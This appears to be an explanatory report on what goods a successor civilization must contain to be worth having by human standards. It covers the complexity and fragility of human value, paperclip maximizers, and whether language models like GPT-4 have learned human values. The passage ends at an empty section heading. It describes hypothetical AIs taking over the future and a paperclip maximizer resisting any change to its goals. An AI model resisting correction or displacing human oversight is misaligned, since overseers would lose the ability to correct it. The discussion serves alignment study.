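# Which goods a successor civilization must contain to be worth having by human standards

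## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A successor civilization is the set of beings and institutions that shapes the long-run future after humans no longer do. Its members might be artificial minds, mixtures of human and machine, or creatures of some other origin. Philosophers have asked since antiquity which things are worth having for their own sake. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied this question to successor civilizations, asking what one would have to contain for humans, judging by their own values, to count it a good outcome. The usual candidates include consciousness, contact with reality, novelty, curiosity, love, humour, art and play. People disagree about which of these a good future could do without and how closely the successors' versions would have to resemble the human ones.

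### Two futures

The essayist Scott Alexander approaches the question through two stories in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He starts with a quarrel between Elon Musk and the Google co-founder Larry Page. According to a Business Insider report he quotes, Page called Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life forms, and Musk answered that yes, he was pro-human. Alexander at first saw an unbridgeable gap in values, but then found that he could imagine futures that would put him on either side.

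In the optimistic story, the AIs are much like humans, only smarter, and have hopes and dreams that a human could still recognize. Some of them merge with people. The machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy while ordinary humans stay on Earth or die out. Humans couldn't understand the new civilization's art, just as a caveman couldn't understand *Ulysses*, but it is still art, and beautiful in its own way. The civilization also has scientific and philosophical questions too deep for us, squabbles between political factions, and monuments to the great robots of the past.

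In the pessimistic story, a paperclip maximizer kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Neither it nor any of its subroutines is conscious. It makes no art, builds no monuments and has no interest in philosophy. It erases the records of human history to use their atoms for paperclips.

The paperclip maximizer is the stock example of a powerful agent whose only final goal is worthless to humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, first described it on a mailing list, according to the LessWrong entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. Bostrom (2003) gave an early print version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, saying that there could be a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture paperclips and which resists every attempt to change that goal.

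The first galaxy must differ from the second in what its inhabitants are like and what they care about. Both have intelligence and technology, and human survival can't be the difference because the optimistic story allows for human extinction.

Alexander expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between his two stories. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and treats the paperclip maximizer as a stereotype that leads people to dismiss futures run by AIs without human preferences. Its evidence for the stereotype's influence is a Twitter poll, which is weak, but the complaint is reasonable if anyone offers paperclips as a forecast. A thought experiment does not have to be likely, but this one cannot show which absence makes the future bad, because every candidate good is missing at once. A harder case is what Bostrom calls a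 "false utopia", a state of affairs that looks desirable now but in which something essential to human flourishing has been permanently lost. To recognize one, a person would need to know which goods matter and why.

### Ends and means

A thing has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is worth having only as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions about why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that something is just good, and that thing has final value.

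Yudkowsky gives the distinction a mathematical form in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* ("terminal" is his word for final). His example is a person whose sister has pneumonia and who wants to give her penicillin. An expected-utility maximizer, meaning an agent that always takes the action with the highest probability-weighted score on a fixed measure of outcomes, would compute for each action A

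EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, U(O) is the score of an outcome, and P(O | A) is the probability of that outcome given the action. Let the sister's survival score 1 and her death 0. If she survives with probability 0.9 on penicillin and 0.3 without it, the two actions come to 0.9 and 0.3, and the agent gives her the drug. Penicillin itself has no entry in U. All its value comes through the probabilities, and an agent who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would stop wanting it at once, with U exactly as before.

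For a paperclip maximizer, U is a count of paperclips. Alexander points out that even this agent will want to study physics, because doing so helps it build better paperclip machinery. But it values physics only as a means, like penicillin. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) describes how the maximizer would invest heavily in research early on, then, as the returns diminished, spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips by the best method it had found. Early enough, both of Alexander's galaxies would have advanced physics, but only in the first would anyone keep studying it after it stopped being useful. Judging successors therefore requires knowing why they do things as well as what they do.

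Humans are not good at identifying their own final values, so any list of them is a hypothesis. Yudkowsky thinks that people do not know these values and can recover them only by what he calls "cognitive archaeology", with plenty of room for mistakes.

Many philosophers say "intrinsic value" where "final value" would be more exact. Christine Korsgaard, in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that the two are distinct. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen explain in *A Distinction in Value* (1999) that intrinsic value depends on a thing's internal properties, while a thing has final value if it is valuable as an end, whatever the reason. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) gives the example of mementos, which people treasure for their connection to someone they care about, and they value that connection in its own right. Similarly, Alexander's robots remember their human forebears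 fondly, and a human might value their civilization partly for that link, without valuing it as a means to anything. A test based only on the civilization's internal properties would leave out this value.

### Judging by human standards

Human standards are what humans value, used to judge an outcome, whether or not anyone else shares those values. Using them does not require believing that they are objectively correct.

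Yudkowsky marks the choice with programmer's notation. He imagines aliens who never tire of a game as long as the pixels change shade a little each time. Their civilization would be "human::boring", meaning boring by the human definition, though the aliens are not bored and are not mistaken about themselves. He also imagines aliens with a stricter sense of repetition than ours, who might look at one day in one human's life and never bother with the rest of us. Each species can apply its own standard consistently, and neither verdict proves the other wrong.

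The question makes sense whether or not one believes in objective moral truths. Someone who does can treat human standards as the best guide to those truths so far, and someone who does not can treat them as what humans care about. The question also does not assume that Page is wrong, because standards held by humans need not favour human bodies. Alexander's robot galaxy does well by human standards, though it may have no humans left in it. People also disagree about which humans should count, and whether to use their present values or the ones they would reach on reflection.

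### Three questions often run together

People who argue about successors tend to confuse three questions: whether the successors matter morally, whether their lives go well for them, and whether their civilization is a good outcome. This report is only about the third.

A being matters morally if it is possible to wrong it. This is separate from the question of what the being aims at, since an AI could merit moral consideration and still have terrible aims. Bradley and Saad (2024), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, make this distinction by counting the mistreatment of AI systems that merit moral consideration as one danger and the creation of unaligned systems that threaten humanity as another.

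How well a life goes for the one living it is also a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a healthy villain. His health is good for him, but it does not follow that his being healthy is good, and one might well think it bad. The two can also differ when no one is a villain. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who spend all of history replaying the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever made. It would presumably be wrong to torture them, and by their own standards they may be having a wonderful time. A human can accept both points and still ask whether a galaxy full of such lives was worth having.

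The answers do affect each other. If the successors can suffer and are miserable, that counts heavily against the outcome. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* separates a good's final value, its value for its own sake, from the question of whose sake the good is for. A friendship can be worth having for its own sake while we have reason to protect it for the friends' sake. So someone can think a civilization should contain love without thinking that lovers matter only because they contain it.

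How the successors come to power is a separate issue. Alexander asks his readers to imagine an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are presumably conscious, distinct individuals with hopes and dreams, but he would still want humans to win, because of basic rights to life, liberty and property. This is an objection to the conquest, and it would hold however splendid the aliens' civilization later became. He also infers that aliens willing to do this are not as superior as they think. The way a takeover happens is therefore some evidence about the civilization that follows it.

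### Three lists of goods

The longest of the well-known lists is William Frankena's, from his textbook *Ethics* (1973). It includes life, consciousness and activity; health and strength; pleasure, happiness and contentment; truth, knowledge and wisdom; and beauty and the experience of it. Its social goods include love, friendship, cooperation, a good reputation and justice in who gets what. The list also includes virtue, a well-proportioned life, power, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, security, adventure and novelty.

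Frankena presented these as candidates that other philosophers had considered when they asked what it is rational to desire for its own sake. He noted that the items overlap and others could be added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the list conspicuously omits the value some people find in wilderness and in animal species. Yudkowsky later brought the list into writing on AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, on a page called *William Frankena's list of terminal values*. That title is more definite than Frankena's own presentation. Frankena was willing to keep every item, provided that what is good in itself is the experience of it. In his view, for example, a truth has no such value until someone knows it, and the value then lies in the knowing. The experience must also be satisfying in some way, and it is better if it involves some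 excellence, as athletics, art and science do. If he is right, every other item on the list depends on consciousness for its value.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness, where boredom means wanting a steady supply of new things to learn. He calls the exercise "a fool's errand" because human nature is so complicated, but he claims that if you lose any one of the three, "you lose most of the expected value of the Future". He also says that if an alien species independently evolved just these few, "we might even want to be friends". The first claim is part of a larger argument that human value is fragile. The second is more hopeful and more hedged, and it does not follow from the first, since three things can each be necessary without being enough together.

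Alexander hopes that successors would have consciousness, individuation (clearly many of them, not one hive mind), and art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He suspects that a future without consciousness might be a total loss. He worries that art and music may depend on peculiarities of human minds, so that ruthless optimization for a specific goal could strip them out.

| | Frankena | Yudkowsky | Alexander |
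|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | consciousness | consciousness | consciousness |
| Finding new things | knowledge, adventure, novelty | boredom | curiosity, science, philosophy |
| Ties between minds | love, friendship, cooperation | sympathy | – |
| Many distinct individuals | – | – | individuation |
| Art and beauty | beauty, aesthetic experience | – | art, music |
| Pleasure | pleasure, happiness | – | – |

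Consciousness is on all three lists, and so is some appetite for the new. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yudkowsky knew Frankena's list and Alexander writes for much the same readers as Yudkowsky. Frankena probably had no reason to mention distinct individuals, since human life always includes them, but love and friendship need at least two parties, so a single galactic mind could have neither. Pleasure, which some philosophers have thought the only final good, is missing from both short lists. Humour and play do not appear by name on any of the three.

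All the lists leave open how closely an alien good must resemble the human one. Frankena separates the content of a good life, its activities and experiences, from its pattern, and cites A. N. Whitehead's view that the pattern should combine novelty and adventure with continuity and tradition. Frankena was thinking of human lives, but one can also ask whether humans care about the content or the pattern of other minds' lives.

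On the content reading, humans value particular goods, such as love or music, in roughly their human form. A civilization without music would then lack something humans value, and nothing else would fully replace it.

On the structural reading, humans value a more abstract pattern that alien minds could realize through different goods. Alexander's robots might then have no music and still have everything humans value, if something else in their lives played the same role.

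## The argument that human value is complex and fragile

The best-known argument for caring about the details of what successors value is Yudkowsky's, in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He concludes that unless goals inherited from humans, reliably and in detail, shape the future, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". The inheritance must include people's morals and also their "metamorals", the standards they use when they revise their morals. Yudkowsky says that the conclusion relies on about three quarters of his posts for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He declines to go through them all again, so any compact version of the argument is a reconstruction. It needs five premises:

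1. Human values came from evolution's shortcuts, and a different history would have left different ones.
2. These values are many, and no simple rule generates them.
3. Other minds, however intelligent, need not share them.
4. Valuable things come into being only where some agent that values them works to bring them about.
5. Human value has several dimensions, and losing any one of certain dimensions would leave a future nearly worthless.

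If all this is right, a successor whose goals do not derive from human ones will probably lack some human values, nothing else will make up for them, and without them its civilization may have almost no value by human standards.

### Where human values came from

Natural selection favours a trait only to the extent that it raises inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives pass on. Yet nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and people who learn about it don't reorganize their lives around it. Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* discusses why they don't.

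He imagines creatures who want genetic fitness and nothing else. They eat because they have worked out that starving creatures have no children, and they give up sweets as soon as sweets do more harm than good. They have no use for contraception. An older woman looks after her grandchildren until she becomes a burden, and then kills herself. Such creatures don't need curiosity as a separate drive, since they can know that inquiry with no particular purpose is often useful.

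Creatures like this are possible in principle. Yudkowsky thinks they failed to evolve because of the order in which mental abilities appeared. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal that finds fat delicious will eat it without foreseeing that this will help it live through the winter. So brains evolved to find many things rewarding, including food, sex, allies, winning arguments and discovering important truths. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already liked. Natural selection's single criterion had become "a thousand shards of desire", and people now pursue chocolate and recordings of Bach whether or not these help them to reproduce.

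This history makes it plausible that human values are numerous and somewhat accidental, though not necessarily equally so. Evolved minds elsewhere would presumably also have started from rewards, so they seem likely to have something like pleasure and pain. A liking for steady novelty is less certain, and a sense of humour seems unlikely. It is harder to guess what an artificial mind would value, since that depends on how it came to be.

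Someone might find it suspicious that evolution, a blind process, happened to produce the right values. Yudkowsky answers that people judge evolution by standards they got from it. He writes that the splintering of reproductive fitness into many human desires "is well, I think, though I'm a human who says so".

### Many values and no short formula

Complexity of value is the thesis that what humans value cannot be compressed into a few simple rules. Computer scientists define the Kolmogorov complexity of a thing as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In these terms, the thesis is that even the shortest adequate specification of human value is long. The length is still finite, because human value judgements come from finite brains.

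Frankena's list gives the thesis some support because its items do not seem to reduce to one another. People who think they do usually point out that one item serves another. Freedom makes people happier, for example, so they might value it only for that reason. An agent that pursued only human happiness might well promote freedom if it had little influence over human affairs, but if it could rebuild brains, it could set them to maximum happiness directly and ignore freedom. Anyone who objects to that result values freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

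A single item can also be complex. Suppose someone asks a very literal AI for worthwhile happiness, and it offers to fill the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. The person explains that this isn't what they meant. The AI then suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre and, after more explanation, a human living in a perfect simulation. The person says that relationships ought to be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something the AI could not have inferred from the earlier ones.

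A more general reason to doubt that a short formula exists comes from counting programs. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of *n* binary digits can be the output of a program that is 11 or more digits shorter, because there are too few short programs. But human values, unlike a string drawn at random, have causes, and things with causes often have regularities. The count therefore does little more than put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a short formula.

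Natural selection equipped people to find fruit and avoid snakes, and the same abilities were later enough to discover general relativity. One explanation is that good factual reasoning has a simple core, a preference for hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. If valuing, unlike factual reasoning, has no such core, a mind that gets many ordinary moral cases right may still go badly wrong on an unfamiliar one.

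An instruction to pursue complex human values can still be short if it refers to humans, as in "Find out what people value and pursue it." All the complexity is then in the people or the records of them, so the instruction works only if there are people to consult or good enough records. A successor civilization with no humans left would need very good records.

### Why nothing else would supply what is missing

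In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that intelligence alone would not lead a mind to correct poor goals, such as replaying one experience for ever, though people often expect it to. Human values "do not emerge in all possible minds" and will not spontaneously appear to overrule the goals a mind already has. A paperclip maximizer would judge even a change to its own goals by how many paperclips would result, and would normally reject the change because it would lead to fewer. Competition would not eliminate minds that lack boredom either, since a maximizer explores for as long as exploring serves its goals.

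Yudkowsky says that the vast majority of possible expected-utility maximizers would behave this way. Whether that is true depends on how one counts possible minds, and he offers no way to count them. Actual successors will also come from human engineering, training on human writing, evolution on another planet, or some mixture of these, not from a random draw over all possible minds. So the premise that other minds need not share human values is secure as a claim about what is possible, but much less secure as a forecast about actual successors.

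The fourth premise, which Yudkowsky sums up as "no free lunch", is that valuable things appear because some agent with the relevant values makes them. Taken strictly, this is false, because nobody designed the wilderness and natural selection produced human beings without valuing anything. Yudkowsky acknowledges this and calls the stupidity of evolution "morally miraculous", meaning that it was lucky by human standards, which are themselves a product of that luck.

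The premise is more convincing as a claim about resources. A civilization worth having needs matter and energy, and nearly every other project could use them too. A powerful agent with no interest in human goods would have no reason to devote resources to them, and it would treat any it found as raw material. Goods can arise by accident, but they would be unlikely to last around such an agent. Much depends, though, on how many resources the agent wants. One that got nearly all it wanted from a single solar system might leave the rest of the universe alone, whereas a paperclip maximizer would always want more matter.

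### Three omissions

To show that a single loss can ruin the whole, Yudkowsky imagines minds that each have almost the entire specification of human value but lack one thing.

A mind with every human value except boredom would find a single highly optimized experience and replay it until the end of time, across all the space it could reach.

Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that knows which feelings humans most enjoy, but not that the feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but has done none of these things. It has become its own experience machine, Robert Nozick's imagined device that simulates any experience a person wants. Yudkowsky says the mind's future would have been good if it had pursued both the feelings and the things they are about.

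The last mind values everything humans do except subjective experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to savour them. Yudkowsky is least confident about this case. He says consciousness still confuses him and he doesn't quite know whether such a mind is possible. But he thinks a universe with no one to witness it "might as well not be".

The evidence here is the reader's own reaction to imagined futures, and some of these isolate a single value better than others. Yudkowsky calls the future full of false feelings boring and repetitive because the mind only imagines that it is meeting new things. That future lacks both novelty and contact with reality, so a reader who recoils from it may be reacting to either loss. Illusions that really did vary would better test whether contact with reality matters on its own.

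He claims that more than one possible loss would destroy all the value of a future, but he says explicitly that not every loss would. A future without chess, or without the taste of sugar, might be fine. A good is essential if a future that lacks it completely would have almost no value, whatever else it contained. Two such goods are enough to support his claim.

His conclusion about any future without detailed human inheritance also requires that successors who did not get their values from humans would probably lack at least one of the essential goods. That may be true, but the essential goods might instead be the ones that other minds are most likely to have. In that case, many human values could fail to be passed on without ruining the future.

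### A good future would be strange

The usual objection to this argument is that it is parochial. Yudkowsky attributes the objection to an imaginary opponent, who can picture a galaxy of agents quite unlike us finding great value in their own goals, and who refuses to bind the future to the prejudices of "four-limbed Squishy Things".

Yudkowsky replies that he has no problem with such a galaxy. He describes beings who do not look human even in their own imaginations, who have pleasures he can't begin to empathize with, trade in unimaginable goods, and live lives whose stories he could never follow. "That's what the Future looks like if things go right", he writes. But he thinks such a future depends on inheriting human values, and he expects a dull one if that inheritance is broken.

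He grew up on science fiction in which the villains enslave aliens for looking different and the heroes learn to value minds unlike their own, and he once believed that people could let go and trust the future. He now thinks the heroes' open-mindedness is itself a human value, which only some humans hold and a paperclip maximizer lacks. A change to human morals is an improvement only by some standard, and as far as he can see, that standard exists only in human brains. An engineer may drop an old design rule to build a better mousetrap, but she does so because of a higher rule about what makes mousetraps good. If she dropped every rule at once, she would end up with a heap of wood shavings instead of a mousetrap.

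He also thinks people who feel relaxed about the far future have not imagined a bad enough one. When asked to imagine alien worlds, they imagine ones they could appreciate. He says they have probably assumed, without noticing, that these worlds contain sentient beings who learn, discover and choose freely, and whose experiences are enjoyable, varied and connected to something outside their own heads.

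That list is short and rather abstract. Many alien ways of life could satisfy it, including Alexander's galaxy of robots with their incomprehensible art. This fits awkwardly with the demand for *detailed* inheritance. Yudkowsky answers that the short English words contain hidden details, as "worthwhile happiness" did. His argument as given does not settle whether the content reading or the structural reading of those words is the right one.

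### Complexity without fragility, and the reverse

People often mention the two theses in one breath, but they are different claims, and neither implies the other.

Human value could be complex without being fragile. Suppose it were the sum of a thousand unrelated goods of equal weight. No short rule would generate the list, so value would be complex. But a civilization that lacked only one of the goods would still have 99.9 per cent of the possible value.

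Human value could also be fragile without being complex. Suppose the only thing worth having were pleasure taken in something real. This theory fits in one sentence, yet it implies that a future of pleasures taken in illusions would be worth nothing, and so would a future full of real achievements that nobody enjoyed. Similarly, a four-digit lock code is easy to write down, but three correct digits do not open the lock.

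The theses are alarming mainly in combination, because complexity creates more opportunities for error and fragility makes each error more serious. Suppose a specification of human value is 1,000 bytes long and, because value is complex, nobody can shorten it much. If value is also fragile, a powerful agent working from only 950 of those bytes may produce nothing of value, rather than 95 per cent of what the full specification would have produced.

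The number of essential goods also matters. Suppose that a successor has an independent 95 per cent chance of inheriting each one. It would inherit all of them about 60 per cent of the time if there were ten (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), but less than one per cent of the time if there were a hundred (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). Yudkowsky's three cases suggest a number nearer the low end, though he never says that three is the total. The calculation assumes that the goods are lost independently, as they might be if a programmer were typing out a list. A successor that got its values in some other way might lose them in a different pattern. How far one good can compensate for the loss of another depends on how goods combine.

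### Forgetting the nostrils

Some critics think Yudkowsky's three imagined minds are misleading because each lacks a good entirely. They compare describing human values to describing a human face. A person describing a face in words may forget to mention nostrils, and an artist who followed the description exactly would draw something horrible. A machine-learning system that has studied thousands of photographs may get a hairline or an ear slightly wrong, but it includes the nostrils, and most people would find most of its faces very face-like. The critics expect successors that learned human values from examples to make similarly mild errors. The resulting civilization might be wonderful, though not the most wonderful one people could have designed with thousands of years to think about it.

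One can accept this and still believe that a future without consciousness would be worthless. The critics are arguing about which mistakes are likely, and they think leaving out consciousness altogether is the kind of mistake people make when they write out a list of values.

Defenders of the fragility thesis reply that a program that generates faces does not search for the *most* face-like image possible. The programs that made this example popular consist of two neural networks, one that produces images and one that scores how likely an image is to be a real photograph. After training, the first network produces images that resemble the photographs. Defenders expect that the image with the highest possible score from the second network would not look human at all. They have some evidence for this, since researchers who search for the image that most strongly activates some part of a network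 tend to get noise and nonsensical fine patterns. Similarly, in planning systems of a related design, giving more weight to the score produces plans that score higher but are less realistic.

The critics answer, correctly, that nobody has to use a network in this way. The comparison with faces therefore cannot settle the matter until we know what successors would do with the values they had learned. A civilization that went on living more or less as people have lived, with variations, would be like the program that generates plausible faces. One that searched for the highest-scoring arrangement of a galaxy would be like the search for the most face-like image, and it would have no examples of the arrangements it was searching among. But a civilization that only copied human life would never become much better than human life, and Yudkowsky hopes for futures that are a great deal better.

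### How close is close?

Critics and defenders of the argument both talk about values that are "slightly" off, but "slightly" means little without a way to measure the distance between two sets of values, or between two futures.

Whether value is fragile depends on how one measures the distance between futures, and different measures can disagree badly. Shifting a photograph by a single pixel may change nearly every number in the file, though a person looking at it sees the same picture. If only the few pixels that make up the eyes are changed, the file hardly differs, but the face looks wrong. Similarly, a recording would not distinguish a galaxy where people talk to each other from one where unconscious machines make the same sounds, yet by most people's standards the two are about as different as galaxies can be. Defenders of the fragility thesis therefore have a more careful version of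 it. Value may not be very fragile if one measures distance as humans do, but an AI has its own way of representing the world, and two futures that are close in that representation may be very different to a human. Nobody has written down the human measure, and value is fragile under the mathematically simple substitutes.

One reply is that machine learning is good at learning concepts too complex for simple hand-written rules. Such rules would quickly fail at recognizing speech or images, but learned systems can do both. The standard counterexample is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people can't see the change, but which a classifier mistakes for something completely different. Optimists attribute these mistakes to training on collections of still pictures, which contain too little information. They expect that a system that could also hear, touch and push things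 would learn nearly the human concept of a tree.

The pessimists accept that an AI will learn the human concept of a tree, but they doubt that the same will hold for values. They point out that a system can predict images very well while sorting things into quite different groups from the ones people use. They also want a way to check. An engineer building the world's largest bridge, they say, does not rely on smaller bridges of the same design having stood up. The optimists answer that they are predicting what will happen, not guaranteeing it. Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof.

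The earlier concession matters more than the guarantee for deciding what a successor civilization must contain. The civilizations are already described in human terms and humans are judging them, so the human measure of distance is the relevant one. The defenders allow that value may be fairly robust by that measure. Total losses would then come from differences that are large in human terms, such as the absence of all experience. A civilization whose sense of friendship was slightly off might be slightly worse.

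### Sensitive to what?

Fragility in this sense is how much worse the outcome becomes by human standards when the agents in charge want something different and everything else stays fixed. This depends on how their wants change and on what "everything else" includes. People who disagree about whether value is fragile have often made different, unstated assumptions about both.

A little mathematics shows why the kind of change matters. Let u(w) be the worth of a world w by human standards, and let u′(w) be the score that the successor actually uses. Let w* be the best reachable world by human standards and w′ the one that the successor likes best. Suppose first that the two scores never differ by more than some small amount ε in any reachable world. Then

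u(w*) ≤ u′(w*) + ε ≤ u′(w′) + ε ≤ u(w′) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds since the successor ranks w′ highest. So a successor that is slightly wrong everywhere does very little harm, because humans lose at most 2ε by their own standards, however powerful it is.

The minds Yudkowsky describes are wrong in a different way. A mind without boredom may agree with humans about every world anyone has lived in, but it scores a world in which one splendid experience repeats forever near the top, while humans, if Yudkowsky is right, score it near zero. A powerful optimizer looks for the world with the highest u′, which leads it to worlds where u′ is too high. A score can therefore be accurate on average, or in every case anyone has tested, and still lead to disaster when an agent maximizes it.

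Direction matters as well as size. For a small step d away from the best world,

u(w* + d) ≈ u(w*) + ½ dᵀHd,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of u at w*. (The first derivatives are zero, because w* is a peak.) In some directions the peak is nearly flat, and moving that way costs almost nothing. In others it falls away steeply. On this picture "is value fragile?" has no single answer, and one has to ask about each good in turn. The formula only covers small steps, however, and successors with a galaxy at their disposal could take very large ones.

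The harm a flawed score does also depends on how hard an agent optimizes for it. A quantilizer, for example, is an agent that picks at random from, say, the best tenth of an ordinary range of actions, instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Given the same flawed score as a maximizer, it is much less likely to end up in the strange worlds where the score fails. Similarly, people whose moral theories differ somewhat, such as one who wants the most total happiness and one who wants the highest average, agree about most practical questions. Their ideals lead to very different outcomes only when someone pursues them to extremes.

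Many people also feel that a future with many powerful agents would be safer than one with a single agent, though it is hard to say exactly why. Agents with different blind spots might each supply what the others leave out, but having more of them would not help if they all lacked the same thing, such as consciousness. They might also bargain until they acted like a single agent with merged goals.

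Critics also say that the fragility argument assumes a sudden takeover by an AI whose values can never change afterwards. Law and social pressure already restrain powerful agents, such as corporations, whose aims do not match human values very well. If AI gains influence slowly, people may be able to correct its values faster than its errors do damage. This is a reasonable point about the transition to a successor civilization, but once humans no longer shape events, the successors must do any correcting themselves, by their own standards. That is presumably why Yudkowsky includes metamorals as well as morals in the inheritance.

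### Values that machines have already learned

Language models have made part of this debate less hypothetical. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) examines what OpenAI's language model GPT-4 implies for the warnings of Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In one of those warnings, your mother is trapped in a building, you wish for her to be far from its centre, and a genie throws her out. You didn't mention that you wanted her alive and unhurt, or anything else you care about. Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar point with the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods. Barnett observes that GPT-4, by contrast, generally does what people mean and gives sensible answers to ethical questions. He concludes that such a model will soon be able to tell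 people whether an outcome is good or bad about as reliably as an ordinary person can. In his view, the complexity of value then shows only that an AI must learn human values, because nobody can program them in by hand.

In what Barnett admits is a rough caricature, the MIRI side replies that the difficulty was always to make an AI *care* about human values, not to make it *understand* them. Barnett agrees that these are different and does not claim that GPT-4 cares. But he distinguishes a third task, which is to produce an explicit function that people can consult and that ranks outcomes roughly as humans would. This takes more than understanding, because a mind that understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 answers when asked. He quotes Soares and others to show that MIRI used to consider this third task hard as well.

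His reading of the record is persuasive on this narrow point, but it gives little assurance of a good successor. A civilization could store a perfect account of what humans valued and do nothing about it, much as a historian can explain the aims of the Aztec priesthood without sharing them. Barnett goes further in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*. He allows that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it, but finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour generalizes, as one might expect of a person. He adds that this does not show that AIs smarter than humans will be easy to align. The evidence for the simpler explanation comes from ordinary use, among people who can correct the model, and a successor civilization would be in a very different position.

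The earlier worry about maximizing also applies here. A model that rates everyday outcomes as well as a person does may still be wrong about whole galaxies, because nobody has checked its ratings of them. An agent that searched for the future the model rated highest might find the equivalent of the image that is all noise. People have never had to rate whole galaxies either, which may explain part of the disagreement with MIRI, because the two sides can mean different things by "human values". Asking people, or GPT-4, can reveal what people say they value now. Their idealized values, meaning what they would value after learning more and reflecting well, are not written down anywhere for a model to learn, and these may be the ones that matter for unfamiliar futures. Barnett regards idealized values as something to hope for, not as the minimum needed to avoid catastrophe.

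Researchers often leave it unclear which of these they are trying to teach. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. It warns that this can reduce complex, culturally specific ideas to a choice between two options. If so, a system can do well on the field's usual measures even though no one has shown that it has learned what people value.

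In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticizes one of its central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. Carlsmith has also asked whether fragility, if real, would set humans against each other as well as against AIs. His question about safety concerns AIs whose motivations and options people control well enough to use their work, but a successor has to meet a different standard. An assistant that wants only to carry out instructions may be safe to use, but a galaxy of such assistants with nobody left to instruct them could contain very little that humans value.

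## How goods combine: when the loss of one ruins the whole

Whether a good is essential depends on how goods combine. If a civilization's worth is the sum of what each of its goods contributes, losing one good removes only that good's contribution. The loss can ruin the whole only if the remaining goods depend on the lost one for their value.

### From adding to multiplying

A family of formulas called power means covers both possibilities and the cases in between. Let xᵢ be how much of good i a civilization has, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as anyone could want), and let wᵢ be that good's weight, with the weights summing to 1. The worth of the civilization is then

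V = (Σ wᵢ xᵢ^r)^(1/r).

The number r determines how well one good can substitute for another. At r = 1 the formula is a weighted sum. As r approaches 0 it becomes a product in which each good is raised to the power of its weight. As r falls without limit, V approaches the level of whichever good is scarcest. If r is 0 or lower, every good with any weight is essential, because V is zero when any one of them is absent. If r is between 0 and 1, no good is essential.

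Suppose there are ten goods of equal weight. The table shows V when one good is missing, when one is at 0.01, and when all ten are at 0.9. In the first two cases, the other nine goods are at their full level of 1. The bottom row multiplies the ten levels together without using the weights.

| Rule | One good missing | One good at 0.01 | All ten at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (r = 1) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
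| r = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Weighted product (r → 0) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| r = −1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Scarcest good (r → −∞) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Plain product of ten factors | 0 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has measured r, and human values may not follow any such formula. But the table helps distinguish some claims that are easy to confuse.

A good can be essential even if a civilization doesn't need much of it. Under the weighted product, a civilization with no love is worth nothing, but one with a hundredth of the ideal amount keeps 63 per cent of the value. Under the scarcest-good rule, it keeps only one per cent. So two people could agree that a successor civilization must contain love but disagree widely about how much it needs.

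Many small shortfalls are a different problem from one total loss. If all ten goods are at 0.9, every power mean is 0.9, while the plain product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The plain product is the weighted product raised to the tenth power, so both always rank two civilizations in the same order. But they give different values for how much better one is than the other, which matters when deciding what risks are worth taking for a better future.

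The line at r = 0 between essential and inessential goods is also less sharp than it looks. At r = 0.1 no good is strictly essential, but losing one of the ten still reduces the total value to 0.9¹⁰ of what it was, again about 0.35.

Using a single r treats all goods alike, which is probably wrong. Yudkowsky, for example, thinks a future might be fine without chess but not without novelty. A mixed formula can give goods different roles. Let c be the level of consciousness, and let V be c times the average of the nine other goods. Losing one of the nine then removes a ninth of the value, while losing consciousness removes all of it. This roughly matches Frankena's view that the other goods have value only in experience. So for each candidate good, we have to ask whether it multiplies the value of the others or only adds to it.

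### Why a near-best future might be rare

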